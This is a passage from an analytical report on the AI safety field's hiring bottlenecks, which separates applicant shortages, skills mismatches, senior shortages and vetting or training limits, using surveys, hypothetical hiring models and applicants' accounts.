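There are few ways to learn the job, and 80,000 Hours found only a couple of relevant training programmes. MATS now also has a stream, described in its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, whose fellows work as junior grantmakers and co-lead investigations. Peter Slattery, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, suggested letting many people make very small grants part-time, judging their results, and giving the best grantmakers more money to allocate. This would train and vet assessors at the same time, though the results of AI safety grants are often hard to judge.

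### Vetting people for fellowships and jobs

Fellowships have a similar problem on a larger scale. Żurek reports that a few receive thousands of applications per cohort, which leaves reviewers very little time for each, and she thinks this may make selection worse. MATS's scoring round for summer 2026 started with 1,991 applications. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need 332 hours, while two reviewers each spending half an hour on every application would need 1,991 hours in total, about a year of full-time work for one person.

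According to Żurek, people who run these programmes are usually very sceptical of using AI to read applications, except to reject the most obviously unsuitable ones. Her evidence is anecdotal, and this may not remain true for long because AI systems are improving quickly.

Programmes also lose much of what they learn about applicants. A reviewer may spend hours assessing someone who narrowly misses a place, and the next programme then assesses them from scratch. Żurek suggests three changes, none of which needs more reviewers. Programmes could invite each other's near misses straight to the second round, share a database of strong candidates who agree to it, and tell people when they met the bar but there was no room.

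Funders discussed the same idea in 2019 and made little progress. Commenters on *EA is vetting-constrained* wanted one application form for several funders. The objection was that a funder would not want to help a project it had rejected as bad find money elsewhere. Someone trying to build such a system replied that successful venture capital firms regularly turn down companies later worth billions, so no funder should trust its own rejections that much. Seven years later another commenter, Larks, asked Coefficient Giving to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund whether it had passed over a project because of its quality or because of the queue.

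The employers whom MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 asked for three changes:

- *Longer observation.* A three-month fellowship often does not show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.
- *Four-week work trials.* These would exist only to find out who works well in a particular organisation, and would let employers screen four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research.
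- *Standard evaluations by mentors.* Fellows would leave with an assessment of their research taste, speed, communication and independence from someone whom employers know. Ordinary academic references are of little use, because every professor calls their students brilliant.

The first two requests seem to conflict, because if three months is too short to reveal independence, four weeks is too. They make sense together only if employers use short trials to reject most candidates and longer ones to choose among the rest. People also learn much less in a four-week trial than in three months with a mentor, so a field that replaced fellowships with trials would identify able people faster but produce fewer of them. Shorter trials alone would not account for the gain, since only about three fit into the length of one fellowship. Each mentor would also have to take more people at a time or spend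 less time on each.

Standard evaluations seem to require the least extra work of the three, because the mentor has already watched the fellow for months and one evaluation can inform ten employers. They would work only if mentors used the scale in the same way and were willing to give low marks. MATS's average mentor ratings have barely changed in recent cohorts, but an average does not show whether individual scores vary enough to be useful.

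### Is this just the senior shortage?

Vetting and training both take senior people's time. Kulveit's experts were senior, and so are the researchers who mentor fellows. MATS Research found that employers are so selective because senior supervision is limited. The shortage of vetting and training capacity may therefore just be a shortage of senior people.

To test whether a shortage of capacity to vet and train newcomers is different from a shortage of senior researchers, the field could add assessors, programme staff or research managers while keeping the number of senior researchers fixed. If it can then take in more newcomers of the same quality, the two claims are different. If nothing changes, they are the same claim. "Senior" here has to mean able to choose research directions. If it included anyone who supervises people, research managers would count as senior, and adding them would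 change the number that is meant to stay fixed.

A hypothetical fellowship has ten senior mentors who can each give 20 hours a week. Each fellow needs five hours, so there are 40 places. A thousand people apply and 60 are suitable, but the staff can assess only 300 applications properly. If those 300 are a random selection, they include 18 suitable people, and 22 places stay empty. With enough assessors to read 700 applications, the programme finds 42 suitable people and fills all its places. Adding more assessors does not increase intake, because the mentors have no time left. If the programme then hires research managers to take over two of the five hours each fellow needs, the same mentors can supervise 66 fellows, and assessing all 1,000 applications lets in all 60 suitable people. Intake has risen from 18 to 60 without any new senior researchers, and further growth would require more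 suitable applicants.

The closest thing to a test comes from Mendel. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled its staff in about a year, its grants also roughly tripled, and the team judged that each dollar did about as much good as before. Its spending went from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with only three people investigating grants. If senior researchers had been the only limit, the extra money should have gone to visibly worse projects. A colleague commented that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in his specialities, because nobody else knew those areas as well.

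The test is imperfect. The team assessed its own results, and it is hard to tell within a year whether a research grant has done any good. Some of the money expanded organisations that already had senior researchers, which is weak evidence of how many newcomers the field can absorb. Other funders and AI companies were growing that year, and the number of senior researchers probably grew too. The assessors Mendel's team wants could have been researchers instead, so hiring them leaves the field with slightly fewer. Even so, this is better evidence than anyone has offered for the opposite view.

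Funders are also short of senior people to manage grantmakers. Assessors themselves don't have to be senior. Muehlhauser wrote that several people had joined his team straight from university or graduate school and had each moved a lot of money within 18 months, although a commenter noted that they had all been to Harvard or Oxford. But he could hire only so many juniors before he needed more experienced managers for them, and Hazell said the same. Another commenter suggested that the team hire managers first, which is sensible if such people exist and will come.

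The evidence on training is thinner. If one research manager makes room for five to ten researchers, as MATS estimates, hiring research managers could raise intake. However, research managers are scarce too, and neither MATS nor Żurek compares how many fellows a programme took before and after hiring them. An employer whose juniors mainly need to learn which experiments are worth running would gain less from a research manager, since only an experienced researcher can teach them that.

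## How to tell which meaning is true

To find out whether research managers raise its intake, a fellowship could hire one and compare the number of fellows before and after. People who call a field "talent-constrained" seldom offer such a count. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020), the blogger agent18 reviewed surveys, careers articles and hiring rounds and concluded that several effective altruism organisations were not short of talent. A reviewer, called STM on the blog, replied that "talent-constrained" had no clear meaning and asked the blogger to restate "X is talent-constrained" as familiar claims that evidence could test.

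Anyone with hiring records can check STM's example, that employers reject most candidates for operations manager who have two years of similar experience. But the claim that a problem is "mainly constrained by research insights" can't be tested until somebody says what would count as evidence, such as published papers solving fewer open questions. STM also criticised the essay for testing one claim with surveys in some places and rejection rates in others. Organisations can say they lack talent and also reject most applicants, so evidence for one does not refute the other.

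STM's last point was that a claim of a researcher shortage should specify a salary, just as a shortage of onions means that there are none at, say, ten rupees a kilo. A respondent to the survey in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) guessed that paying 50 per cent more might bring in 10 per cent more hires and add about 30 per cent to total costs, since existing staff would need a rise too.

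The blogger's second version, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, made narrower claims, but some were soon in doubt. The blogger had heard that an AI centre at the American defence department wanted hundreds of people, and took this as proof that government had many jobs in AI policy. Three hours of checking suggested that the centre had hired about 40 people in two years, perhaps ten of them for policy.

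The second version was testable, but it mainly tested whether employers had hired as many people as they set out to, which is the wrong question. Open Philanthropy wanted five research analysts and hired five. An employer that can train only five people will set out to hire five, so meeting the target doesn't explain why the target wasn't ten.

### What each claim predicts

The table gives what employers and funders should see if only one of the four claims holds, at the salaries they now offer.

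| | Applicant shortage | Skills mismatch | Senior shortage | Vetting and training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Fewer able applicants than posts, even after staff examine everyone | Many able applicants, few with the skills that certain posts need | Many able juniors, few people who can lead | More than staff can examine, or more able newcomers than they can train |
| Unfilled posts | Most kinds | A few kinds, while others fill easily | Senior posts; many junior posts never get advertised | Most kinds, although able people applied |
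| Time to hire | Long, mostly before a suitable person applies | Long for the scarce skills, short for the rest | Long for senior posts | Long, mostly between application and decision |
| Supervisors' load | Free places | Free places in the teams that cannot hire | Full | Free places if vetting is the limit, full if training is |
| Unread proposals at funders | Few | Few; funders read most and reject many as the wrong kind | Few from people able to lead a project | Many, with long waits |
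| What would help | More able applicants, perhaps through higher pay | Retraining, recruiting from other fields, looser requirements | Experienced hires, promotions | Assessors, shared references, programme staff |

The number of applications does little to show which claim is true, because three of the four are compatible with a very large number. The number of unfilled posts is little better, since we would expect some under all four claims. The useful figures are how many applicants the staff examined closely, how many of those were good enough, and how many more people the supervisors could have taken on, but few employers publish them.

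With those figures, an employer could rule out some explanations for its own vacancies. If staff examine every applicant and find more suitable people than posts, suitable applicants are not scarce. If the empty posts need the same skills as posts that fill within two weeks, there is no skills mismatch. If supervisors have free places and the empty posts are junior, a lack of senior people is not the cause. If staff examined everyone, decided quickly and had room to train newcomers, more assessors or mentors would not have helped. If supervisors have no free places, that fits two columns, and the test with research managers would distinguish between them.

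Application dates, which any hiring system records, also help. Suppose a post stays open for nine months. If the person hired applied in the second week, the employer spent more than eight months deciding. If they applied in the eighth month, the employer was probably waiting for somebody suitable.

Employers share applicants, so findings about one employer don't directly apply to the whole field. A claim about the field needs a count of individual applicants across employers, and nobody in the debate has published one.

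### An organisation with 12 posts

A hypothetical safety organisation has money for 12 new posts. Of the 400 people who apply, 40 could do the work. The organisation's three senior researchers can each supervise four people, and they already supervise eight in total, so they can take on four more. The staff have time to examine 60 applicants closely.

Suppose for now that the staff pick those 60 at random. One applicant in ten is able, so they should find about six able people. They can supervise only four, so they hire four, and eight posts stay empty. The number of hires is the smallest of three numbers: the posts the organisation can pay for (12), the able people it finds (6) and the new people its supervisors can take on (4).

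| Change | Able people found | Free places | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 more applicants of the same quality | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 more applicants, none of them able | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Money for 24 posts instead of 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 120 examinations instead of 60 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| A fourth senior | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| A fourth senior and 120 examinations | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Two more seniors and 120 examinations | 12 | 12 | 12 |

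More applicants of the same quality would not lead to more hires, and neither would money for more junior posts. More applicants who cannot do the work would lead to fewer hires, because some of the limited examinations would go to them. Adding a fourth senior staff member would allow two more hires, and also doubling the number of examinations would allow another two.

The order of the changes affects which shortage seems to matter. Somebody who doubles the examinations first sees no change in hiring and may conclude that vetting was never a problem. Adding the fourth senior afterwards raises hiring from four to eight, so the senior seems to account for the whole increase. Two people who have each watched one such change can therefore disagree in good faith about what the organisation lacked.

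The organisation may not need a donor to get its fourth senior, because eight of its posts are empty and it could turn one into a senior post if a suitable person would take it. With two more seniors and 120 examinations, the three numbers all equal 12, and increasing only one of them no longer helps. A donor who then wanted to fund more posts would also have to pay for supervisors and assessors.

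Six able people is only an average. With 60 random picks from this pool, there is about a 12 per cent chance of finding three or fewer able ones, and in those rounds vetting holds the organisation back even with only three seniors. One hiring round is therefore weak evidence about which limit usually matters.

The model also has employers examine applicants at random, which real employers don't do. If a quick look at each CV removed half the applicants but none of the able ones, 40 of the remaining 200 would be able, and 60 examinations would find 12 able people instead of six. If the half removed included a quarter of the able people, 60 examinations would find nine. A decent first screen can therefore find more able people without extra assessors.

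Hiring people who need little supervision would also make room for more than four hires, as it did in the laboratory described earlier. The model also treats people as either able or not, so it leaves out what an employer gains by choosing the best four of 20 able people instead of hiring the only four it found. Seniors often do the examining themselves, so a fourth senior might add both examinations and supervision. These factors change the numbers, but the smallest limit still determines how many people start work.

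### Four causes, one result

With different figures, the same result (four hires and eight empty posts) can come from other causes.

| Cause | Applicants | Able | Examined | Free places | Who or what would add a hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior shortage (the original case) | 400 | 40 | 60 | 4 | Another senior |
| Vetting limit | 400 | 40 | 40 | 12 | More examinations |
| Applicant shortage | 40 | 4 | 40 | 12 | More able applicants |
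| Skills mismatch | 400 | 40, all researchers | 400 | 12 | Security engineers |

In the applicant shortage, the staff examine all 40 people who apply, hire the four who are able to do the work, and still have supervisors with time to spare. Twenty more applicants of the same quality would bring two more hires. The staff can examine only 60 people, so applicants beyond that would bring no more hires until the staff could examine more.

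In the skills mismatch case, four of the posts are for researchers and eight are for security engineers. The staff examine everyone and find 40 able researchers and no security engineers, so they turn away 36 of the researchers while eight posts stay empty.

An outsider who sees only the vacancies and the hires can't tell these cases apart. Knowing the number of applicants would let them identify the applicant shortage but not distinguish the other three cases, which all start with 400 applicants.

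People disagreed about what Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round showed. More than 100 applicants had strong CVs and seemed committed to its mission. It interviewed 59 people, offered trials to 17 and hired the five analysts it wanted. Many readers took the strong field as proof that the foundation was no longer "talent-constrained". In the 2020 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd said that a foundation with billions of dollars could easily have paid for a sixth analyst. He thought it might have lacked managers, people to train newcomers, or the ability to tell which applicants were exceptional, or that the sixth-best person might have been much weaker than the fifth. He concluded that Open Philanthropy still lacked people who could start work with little training.

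The foundation's own account suggests that it was limited by its capacity to vet and train people. It said it was weak at assessing and using the people available, and it expected several of those it turned down to do well there in future. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the round, wrote that judging who suited the job usually took about two months of an in-person trial. But a large gap in quality between the fifth and sixth candidates would also fit the record, and only the foundation's private assessments could rule that out.

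### What the price of a hire does not show

The best-known evidence that effective altruism was "talent-constrained" came from asking employers how much their staff were worth to them in money. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people in 2017 and 37 in 2018, mostly at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the 2018 results. That year's survey asked respondents to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years, and to say how much money they would need today to be indifferent to the loss.

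| Money needed for the loss of a recent hire | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5 million to $19 million | $0.38 million to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1.0 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each part. In 2018 the answer at the 90th percentile was more than 50 times the answer at the 10th, for both senior and junior hires. The jump in the senior median from $1 million to $3 million may partly reflect a change of wording, from a person being unavailable to hire for a further three years in the 2017 question to a person having to leave in the 2018 one. The figures are also not specific to AI safety. Only seven of the 2018 respondents came from AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible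 AI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. Others worked on global health, animal welfare or the movement itself.

An employer can put a $3 million price on a researcher without urgently needing more people. In the invented organisation, the director might sincerely put a very high price on each of her four new researchers, while another hiring round would add nobody because her senior staff have no room to take on anyone else. A commenter from 80,000 Hours made a related point under *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, a 2018 forum post on why employers with such valuable staff did not hire faster. If an organisation spends $1 million a year and does $10 million of good, a hire who adds $1 million raises its output by 10 per cent. That hire is worth having, but the managers may have a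 better use for the months that hiring takes.

In the 2018 survey, web developers were among the typical junior hires respondents had in mind, and the median junior price was $450,000. Yet when the same people chose the skills the movement as a whole would need more of over the next five years, nobody picked web development, and only six picked it for their own organisation. The median covers all kinds of junior staff, so respondents may have valued web developers at less than that. Even so, an employer can place a high value on keeping its current developer without needing a second one.

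A high price does not show which of the four claims is true either. 80,000 Hours' later notes, *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, give four possible explanations for the figures.

Respondents may have been wrong. Most seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than to think of everything money could replace.

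Respondents may also have given high figures because their organisations could raise funds whenever they liked and had few good uses for another dollar. If each extra dollar did only 30 cents' worth of good there, it would take $3 million, the 2018 median for a senior hire, to make up for losing $900,000 worth of work. Respondents could have imagined passing the money on to another organisation, but 80,000 Hours doubted that they did.

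The price an organisation puts on a recent hire can also include the cost of finding a replacement, since the hire has already got through the search and some of the training. If hiring takes a month of a senior person's time, and the organisation values that month at $100,000, then somebody already in the job is worth $100,000 more than an equally good stranger. High prices that arise this way would be evidence of a vetting limit. 80,000 Hours staff discussed how large the effect might be under the forum post, and one very roughly estimated that a month of senior time was worth five months of junior time. That is 14 per cent of a three-year junior hire, so it would account for only a small part of the price. A longer search or a failed hire would raise that share.

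Finally, good hires may be much better than the next-best candidates. In the notes' example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that time, they are worth $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the employer. The ratio is this large because the manager's time is so valuable, not because able applicants are scarce. If that time were worth only $20,000, the best candidate would be worth $130,000 and the runner-up $90,000, a difference of about 44 per cent.

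More carefully considered answers might have been more informative. Suppose each new researcher in the invented organisation does $300,000 of good a year beyond the salary. If the director ignores that she could replace a researcher who leaves, she will ask for $900,000 for three years. But if one of the two able applicants left over from the last round could start within three months, the real loss is about $75,000 plus any difference in quality. In the version with an applicant shortage, nobody is waiting, and the loss could be the full $900,000. An answer that allowed for replacements would therefore be low in the first case and high in the second. The survey did not record whether respondents had allowed for replacements, so a reader cannot use the answers to tell the two cases apart.

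In 2018, 80,000 Hours said it had little confidence in the answers and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. The person who wrote the question later commented under the forum post that the question's framing was probably a mistake, because the value of an existing employee differs from the value of the next hire by more than most readers had realised.

Better evidence comes from the 2017 survey, in which 18 respondents estimated how much more good their organisation would do if its funding doubled for three years, and how much more if its applicant pool doubled in size, adjusted for quality. The median answers were 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. The director of the invented organisation should answer zero for applicants, since more of them would not give her any free places. So the answers are some evidence that most of the surveyed organisations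 had room for better applicants. However, 80,000 Hours warned that respondents may have understood the doubling in different ways. A respondent who pictured twice as many ready-made team leaders would have been describing a shortage of senior staff.

Written comments in the same survey show that people can give high ratings for different reasons. 80,000 Hours asked people who had given a high rating on the preceding question what they would do with more money to attract talent. One saw no way to buy more qualified people, because "They just don't really exist." Another thought the difficulty was learning to trust and train people, not a shortage of people who could eventually do the work. The first comment describes an applicant shortage or a skills mismatch, and the second a vetting and training limit.

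The 2019 survey used a scale that distinguished some of these meanings. As agent18 quotes it, the lowest score for talent meant that an employer could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them. So an organisation whose only problem is a lack of supervisors should give itself the lowest score. The organisations gave themselves about three out of five, which suggests that many felt they lacked suitable people, if they read the scale closely.

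Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* again asked leaders how valuable different kinds of hire were. Twenty-five people at the forum and seven from other organisations responded.

Better questions have been available for years. 80,000 Hours drafted one in which a genie offers an employer either a new applicant, as far ahead of the next-best candidate as its last hire had seemed to be, or a sum of money to give to any organisations it likes. This would account for the person the employer could have hired instead, and for employers that have no use for more money themselves. A commenter on the forum post preferred to ask how hard jobs were to fill, how pay compared with pay elsewhere, and whether higher salaries, more recruiting or more publicity would help. Neither proposal includes a question about how many more people the managers could supervise, which determined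 how many people the invented organisation hired.

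## Contradictory advice about careers

Few job seekers studied how 80,000 Hours had worded its survey questions. Many knew only the phrase "talent-constrained" and concluded that, because the field was short of talent and they were talented, somebody would soon hire them. They also concluded that they should not earn to give, because the field did not lack money. Years of reading 80,000 Hours gave agent18 this impression.

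"Talent-constrained" gives suitable applicants reason to expect a job only if it means an applicant shortage, with fewer suitable people than posts. But 80,000 Hours usually meant a skills mismatch or a senior shortage, as its four 2018 profiles show. A laboratory that cannot find a research lead has no job for a graduate who needs a lead's supervision.

The conclusion about donating is weaker still. The 80,000 Hours definition compares taking a job with donating, for somebody who could take the job. 80,000 Hours wrote in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (October 2018) that its survey figures matter most to a person who already has an offer. Even then the figures are too high, because the employer has to train the newcomer and learn to trust them. People without an offer have only a chance of a job, and can usually keep donating while they apply.

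The phrase contributed to the mistake. One commenter on that post found it odd to call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more money. Yet employers were calling themselves "talent-constrained" when they had no room for the talent already available.

Another commenter said that employers would hire nearly everyone who cleared a very high bar for senior jobs, since such people need little supervision, but that junior jobs would always have more good candidates than places, because even a full-time manager could not look after dozens of juniors. The commenter imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that these jobs do far more good than hers and that employers want good people. She gives up a promising career, spends an unhappy period applying, and ends up worse off.

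### One applicant's year

Four months later, in February 2019, a real applicant described a similar year under a pseudonym in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In 12 months they applied for 20 positions in long-term future research, effective altruism movement building and grantmaking, and received no offers. Only a few of the positions concerned AI directly.

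The applicant listed the hours spent on each application, counting travel time at half. The total was 298 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks.

| Outcome | Applications | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected after what seemed to be the final stage | 5 | 99 |
| Rejected at another stage | 10 | 163 |
| Employer hired nobody, or never replied | 2 | 11 |
| Applicant withdrew | 3 | 25 |

One of the ten rejections in the second row was for a research grant application that took 40 hours. Applying to a scholars' programme at the Future of Humanity Institute took 50. The applicant guessed that the total time would roughly double if it included finding posts, choosing among them and checking visa rules. Four of the 20 application processes included pay for some of the time.

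Employers who rejected the applicant at the last stage usually said that the applicant was good enough to hire but that someone else was better. They may have been softening the rejection, as employers often do. If what they said is true, each of those jobs had at least two suitable candidates, so there was no shortage of applicants for them.

The applicant had thought that the organisations were desperate for people and that getting a job would be easy. They blamed themselves for this, but said it was an easy impression to get from several conferences, dozens of conversations and most of 80,000 Hours' advice. They had not thought most of these jobs were clearly better than working on biosecurity elsewhere or taking a master's degree in machine learning. But 80,000 Hours emailed them about jobs in the movement and never about jobs in biosecurity, a large field where they would have had to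 search for themselves. While they believed offers were easy to get, applying for one more job always seemed sensible.

Personal advice did not correct the impression. The applicant had sent ten well-informed people the same list of options. Six ranked a research analyst post at Open Philanthropy first, and the ten split almost evenly over the next-best choice. More than one person seriously encouraged the applicant to try for the job of chief operating officer there, which went to the head of operations from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

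### How typical the case was

Luke Muehlhauser, who had just run Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, suspected that the applicant was "a bit of an outlier" in the number of applications and the time spent. But from what he saw in that round, he thought the applicant's post was right about the job market. The applicant agreed that they knew nobody else who had applied for so many jobs. They did know several people with similar records who had applied for at least five and got none, and more wrote to them privately.

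Other applicants' experiences varied widely. A graduate of one of the world's top ten or so universities had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, and described worsening depression and anxiety. Another commenter had spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and won a place on the same scholars' programme that had rejected the first applicant. A third had spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, plus a week and a half on a paid trial, and received more than one offer. People with striking experiences are more likely to comment, so these accounts are not evidence of how often strong candidates fail.

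Commenters also disagreed about the hiring processes. An employee of the tech company Wave said its engineers went through four stages in under ten hours, and suggested that these organisations reject people earlier. Others replied that software firms have well-established tests, and that the applicant's processes were long partly because strong candidates get past the early filters. Someone who had applied for about 10 jobs in the movement and about 20 elsewhere said the processes were similar in length, but the movement's employers paid applicants better for their time.

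At least one fault was easy to fix. Open Philanthropy told applicants that people had usually spent two to eight hours on one of its tests but set no limit. The applicant spent 16 hours, and three acquaintances spent 8, 16 and 24. Muehlhauser called the missing limit an oversight and added one.

Muehlhauser thought there were many good alternatives to the 20 most competitive jobs, such as training in machine learning, American AI policy or cybersecurity. A commenter replied that trusted advisers disagreed about almost every alternative but agreed about jobs in the movement, so those jobs looked like the safe choice. One had advised the commenter against cybersecurity, which Muehlhauser particularly recommended.

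### The correction and its limits

80,000 Hours published its correction in November 2018, after most of the applicant's year had passed. It wrote that confusion had been growing since it began promoting "talent gaps" in 2015, and added, "This is partly our fault." It also admitted that it had not worked out how to get people who might land valuable direct jobs to take them seriously without suggesting that donors do little good.

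It advised writers to describe the person a field needs and how readers could tell whether they fit. It advised readers to list options that would relieve a specific shortage, including options outside the movement, and to test their fit with little effort, for example by talking to a few people or sending an application. Because any one option would most likely fail, they should keep a good backup and probably not leave their jobs. Earning to give remained a high-impact choice for people whose skills did not match.

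This avoids the conclusion that nobody talented should earn to give. It works less well as a plan for the 2019 applicant, who in effect tested their fit 20 times. One application takes little time, but the 20 took 298 hours, and reaching late stages encouraged the applicant to continue. A reader following the advice needs to limit their total hours as well as the hours spent on each test.

Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, objected to the new wording in *The career and the community*. He worried that people would misread "skills-constrained" much as they had misread "talent-constrained". He cited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy group led by Jason Matheny, and valued its team at least as much for their networks, credentials and knowledge of American politics as for their skills. Readers who heard of a "skill gap" might study hard and neglect the rest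 of their *career capital*, everything that puts them in a better position to do good later.

The objection is fairer to the slogan than to the article under it, since one of the four profiles 80,000 Hours listed was a person with the career capital for influential government posts. But Ngo's point was that headlines reach more people than articles do. He had looked for work believing that it would be easy to get into AI safety, an idea he had picked up mostly from other students and could not recall reading in any 80,000 Hours article.

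Ngo also thought that employers added to the problem without saying anything false. Each has a reason to encourage as many applications as possible, and together they make these jobs seem the obvious ones to want. He advised most people to spend the first few years of their careers building career capital, often outside the movement. He guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer, though he called this guess very uninformed.

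### Publishing the profile and the odds

The commenter who imagined Alice had proposed that employers advertise the two kinds of post differently. Where they would take almost everyone who qualifies, they should publish a description of the person they want, such as a philosopher with publications in a named area, and ask anyone who fits it to get in touch. For junior posts, they should publish the number of applicants per place (the commenter's example was 12 to 1) and suggest other good first steps for people who do not get in.

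The 2019 applicant wanted employers to state how many people applied last time, how long the whole process might take and how many personal invitations they had sent. The number of invitations mattered because candidates misread them. A friend of the applicant who received a warm, well-written invitation described it as "really close" to a job offer. Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy's invitations were only lightly personalised and that its hiring committee was discussing the problem.

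The ratio of applicants to places is weak evidence, as explained earlier. It would be more useful to know how many rejected finalists the employer would have been glad to hire. If there were five, the post did not lack suitable applicants. If there were none and the post stayed empty, someone who fits the profile should apply at once.

### The same complaint in 2025 and 2026

Confusion over "talent-constrained" continued after the correction. In 2024, *On failing to get EA jobs* called for employers to begin with short applications and save long tasks for later stages. In July 2025, Siobhan Ball asked in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* why the phrase was still in use. She had applied for about 25 posts since January. Each had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one, at Open Philanthropy, had attracted more than 1,200. She thought most posts needed ordinary skills in communications or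 fundraising, which many applicants had, and that employers could fill them from candidates they already knew.

One commenter agreed that the supply of candidates far exceeded the number of jobs but said there could still be shortages. They knew of tens or hundreds of people they would be keen to hire as researchers, but found it much harder to find someone who could develop a strategy for a research area and carry it out alone. This is a shortage of senior people, so it gives good researchers without those skills no reason to expect a job.

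A commenter who works with animal charities said her organisation had listed about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers re-advertised 18 per cent of the roughly 380 jobs it classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. Re-advertising is better evidence of a shortage than opinion, because it usually means a search has failed. However, the high-impact group included jobs in areas where the organisation had already identified a skills shortage, so the definition explains some of the difference. The figures also do not cover AI safety.

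In February 2026, *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asked why employers did not create more jobs if the problems were so urgent and money was available. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two explanations: applicants with excellent credentials often lack the particular skills and knowledge of the field that a post requires, and there are too few managers to absorb new staff.

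In this report's terms, Barnes was describing both a skills mismatch and a vetting and training limit. The writer replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will always pick the one who needs the least supervision, so employers may look for a narrow profile because they have so many people to choose from. The writer added that technology companies that needed staff during the pandemic hired imperfect candidates and trained them, and that if management was the limit, funders should be paying for managers and training. That last point is a good one, though money helps only to the extent that there are managers to hire.

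Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, objected to the advertising. He imagined a restaurant that promotes its jackfruit tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Hearing that the tacos really are delicious would not console the others. He thought the restaurant could keep advertising if it said it had tacos only for the first 50. Larks answered that a queue can make a restaurant more attractive. That may well be true of jobs too, but applicants can lose weeks of work.

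### Applying at long odds

People with a small chance of getting a job may still have reason to apply. A commenter on Ball's post compared the expected value of a job application with the time it takes, as Pivotal's calculator does for fellowships. If a job is worth $20,000 more to someone than their alternative, a 1 per cent chance of getting it is worth $200. At $20 an hour, a one-hour first stage costs $20, but a full 40-hour process costs $800.

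Most applicants don't go through every stage. Suppose one in five goes on to a nine-hour test and one in 20 reaches a 30-hour trial. The average applicant then spends 4.3 hours, worth $86, which is well below the $200 expected value of applying. An applicant who reaches the trial has a 20 per cent chance of getting the job, worth $4,000, and the remaining work takes only $600 of their time.

The same reasoning makes the 2019 applicant's year look less foolish. If each of 20 applications had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, all of them would fail 36 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance, the figure is 12 per cent. Each application may have been worthwhile, and the year may have been partly bad luck. The applicant later said that, with a realistic view of the odds, they would have tried for a few of these posts while also looking for work in biosecurity.

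Encouraging unlikely applicants can also help employers. Muehlhauser said that processing applications did not waste Open Philanthropy's time, and that some recent hires would probably not have applied without encouragement. His team often had no idea whether a candidate with a middling test score would suit the job, so a rejection is weak evidence about ability.

The time applicants spend as a group is harder to justify. Anaeli V., commenting on the 2026 post, argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse. A rough calculation partly supports this. If ability follows a bell curve and test scores have a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, the top scorer among 100 random applicants will be, on average, 1.0 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) better than the average applicant. The top scorer among 1,000 will be 1.3 standard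 deviations better. If the other 900 applicants spend three hours each, that improvement takes 2,700 hours, about a year and a half of one person's working time. This might be worthwhile when hiring a head of research, but it is hardly worthwhile when hiring a junior assistant.

### A graduate and a manager

The right advice depends on which of the four claims is true and on who is asking. One person might be a recent graduate with a good machine-learning degree, no work experience and $3,000 a year to give away. Another might have managed hospital operations for 15 years, lead 30 people and donate $40,000 a year. The fourth claim, the limit on vetting and training, has two rows in the table because its two parts call for different advice.

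| If the field has | The graduate should | The manager should |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant shortage | Apply now, widely | Apply now, even for less senior posts |
| A skills mismatch | Retrain in a scarce skill | Apply now if management is scarce; otherwise keep donating |
| A senior shortage | Gain experience first | Apply now to lead teams or operations, but not to direct research |
| A vetting limit | Seek a fellowship, for a reference that employers trust | Offer a short trial and references |
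| A training limit | Learn at a company or university that has room to teach | Apply now to supervise others |

The evidence in earlier sections supports different rows for different jobs. In junior technical research the graduate faces plenty of competition, so she should not count on an offer. It is worth applying to a few fellowships, because a mentor's reference would help her with employers who cannot assess every applicant. Meanwhile she should take the best job she can get, inside or outside the field, with a manager who will teach her. She would be unwise to live on savings for a year while she applies. One commenter who succeeded in 2018 had started with more than $10,000 and could have moved back in with their parents.

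Retraining is riskier for her, because by the time she has the skill, employers may have filled their posts or want a different skill. It makes most sense for skills that are also useful elsewhere, such as security engineering. If she is an American citizen willing to move to Washington, she should also apply for government posts now, since there is plausibly a shortage of applicants.

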